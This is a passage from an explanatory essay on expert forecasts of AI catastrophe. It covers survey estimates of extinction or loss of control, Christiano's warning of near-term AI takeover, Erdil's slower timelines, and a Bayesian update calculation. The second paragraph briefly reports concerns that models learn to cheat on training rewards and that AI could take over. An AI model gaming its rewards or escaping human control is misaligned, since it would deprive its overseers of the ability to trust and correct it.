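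Specialists in these risks are more worried. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future by 2100, from any cause. The Oxford participants had put the overall chance of extinction at 19%. The total has risen only modestly, even though AI has advanced enormously and nanotechnology is now rarely discussed. Some of the rise may come from the broader definition, which counts permanent loss of control as well as extinction.

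Some experts now think the danger is close. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to cheat. Hinton said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control.

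Ege Erdil, a researcher who studies the economics of AI, expects slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the automation of all work was 2040. He disagrees with Christiano more about speed than about whether a superintelligence would be safe. But speed matters a great deal, because another ten years would give people more time to find and correct mistakes.

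The next few years will test the urgent forecasts much more severely than the cautious ones. Suppose that "high risk" means 50% and that a sceptic puts the chance of a takeover by the end of 2029 at 2%. If there is no takeover by then, the odds in favour of Christiano's view should fall by about half:

$$\frac{1 - 0.50}{1 - 0.02} \approx 0.51$$

The same three quiet years would barely change the estimate of somebody who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe over the whole century, since most of that risk would still lie ahead.
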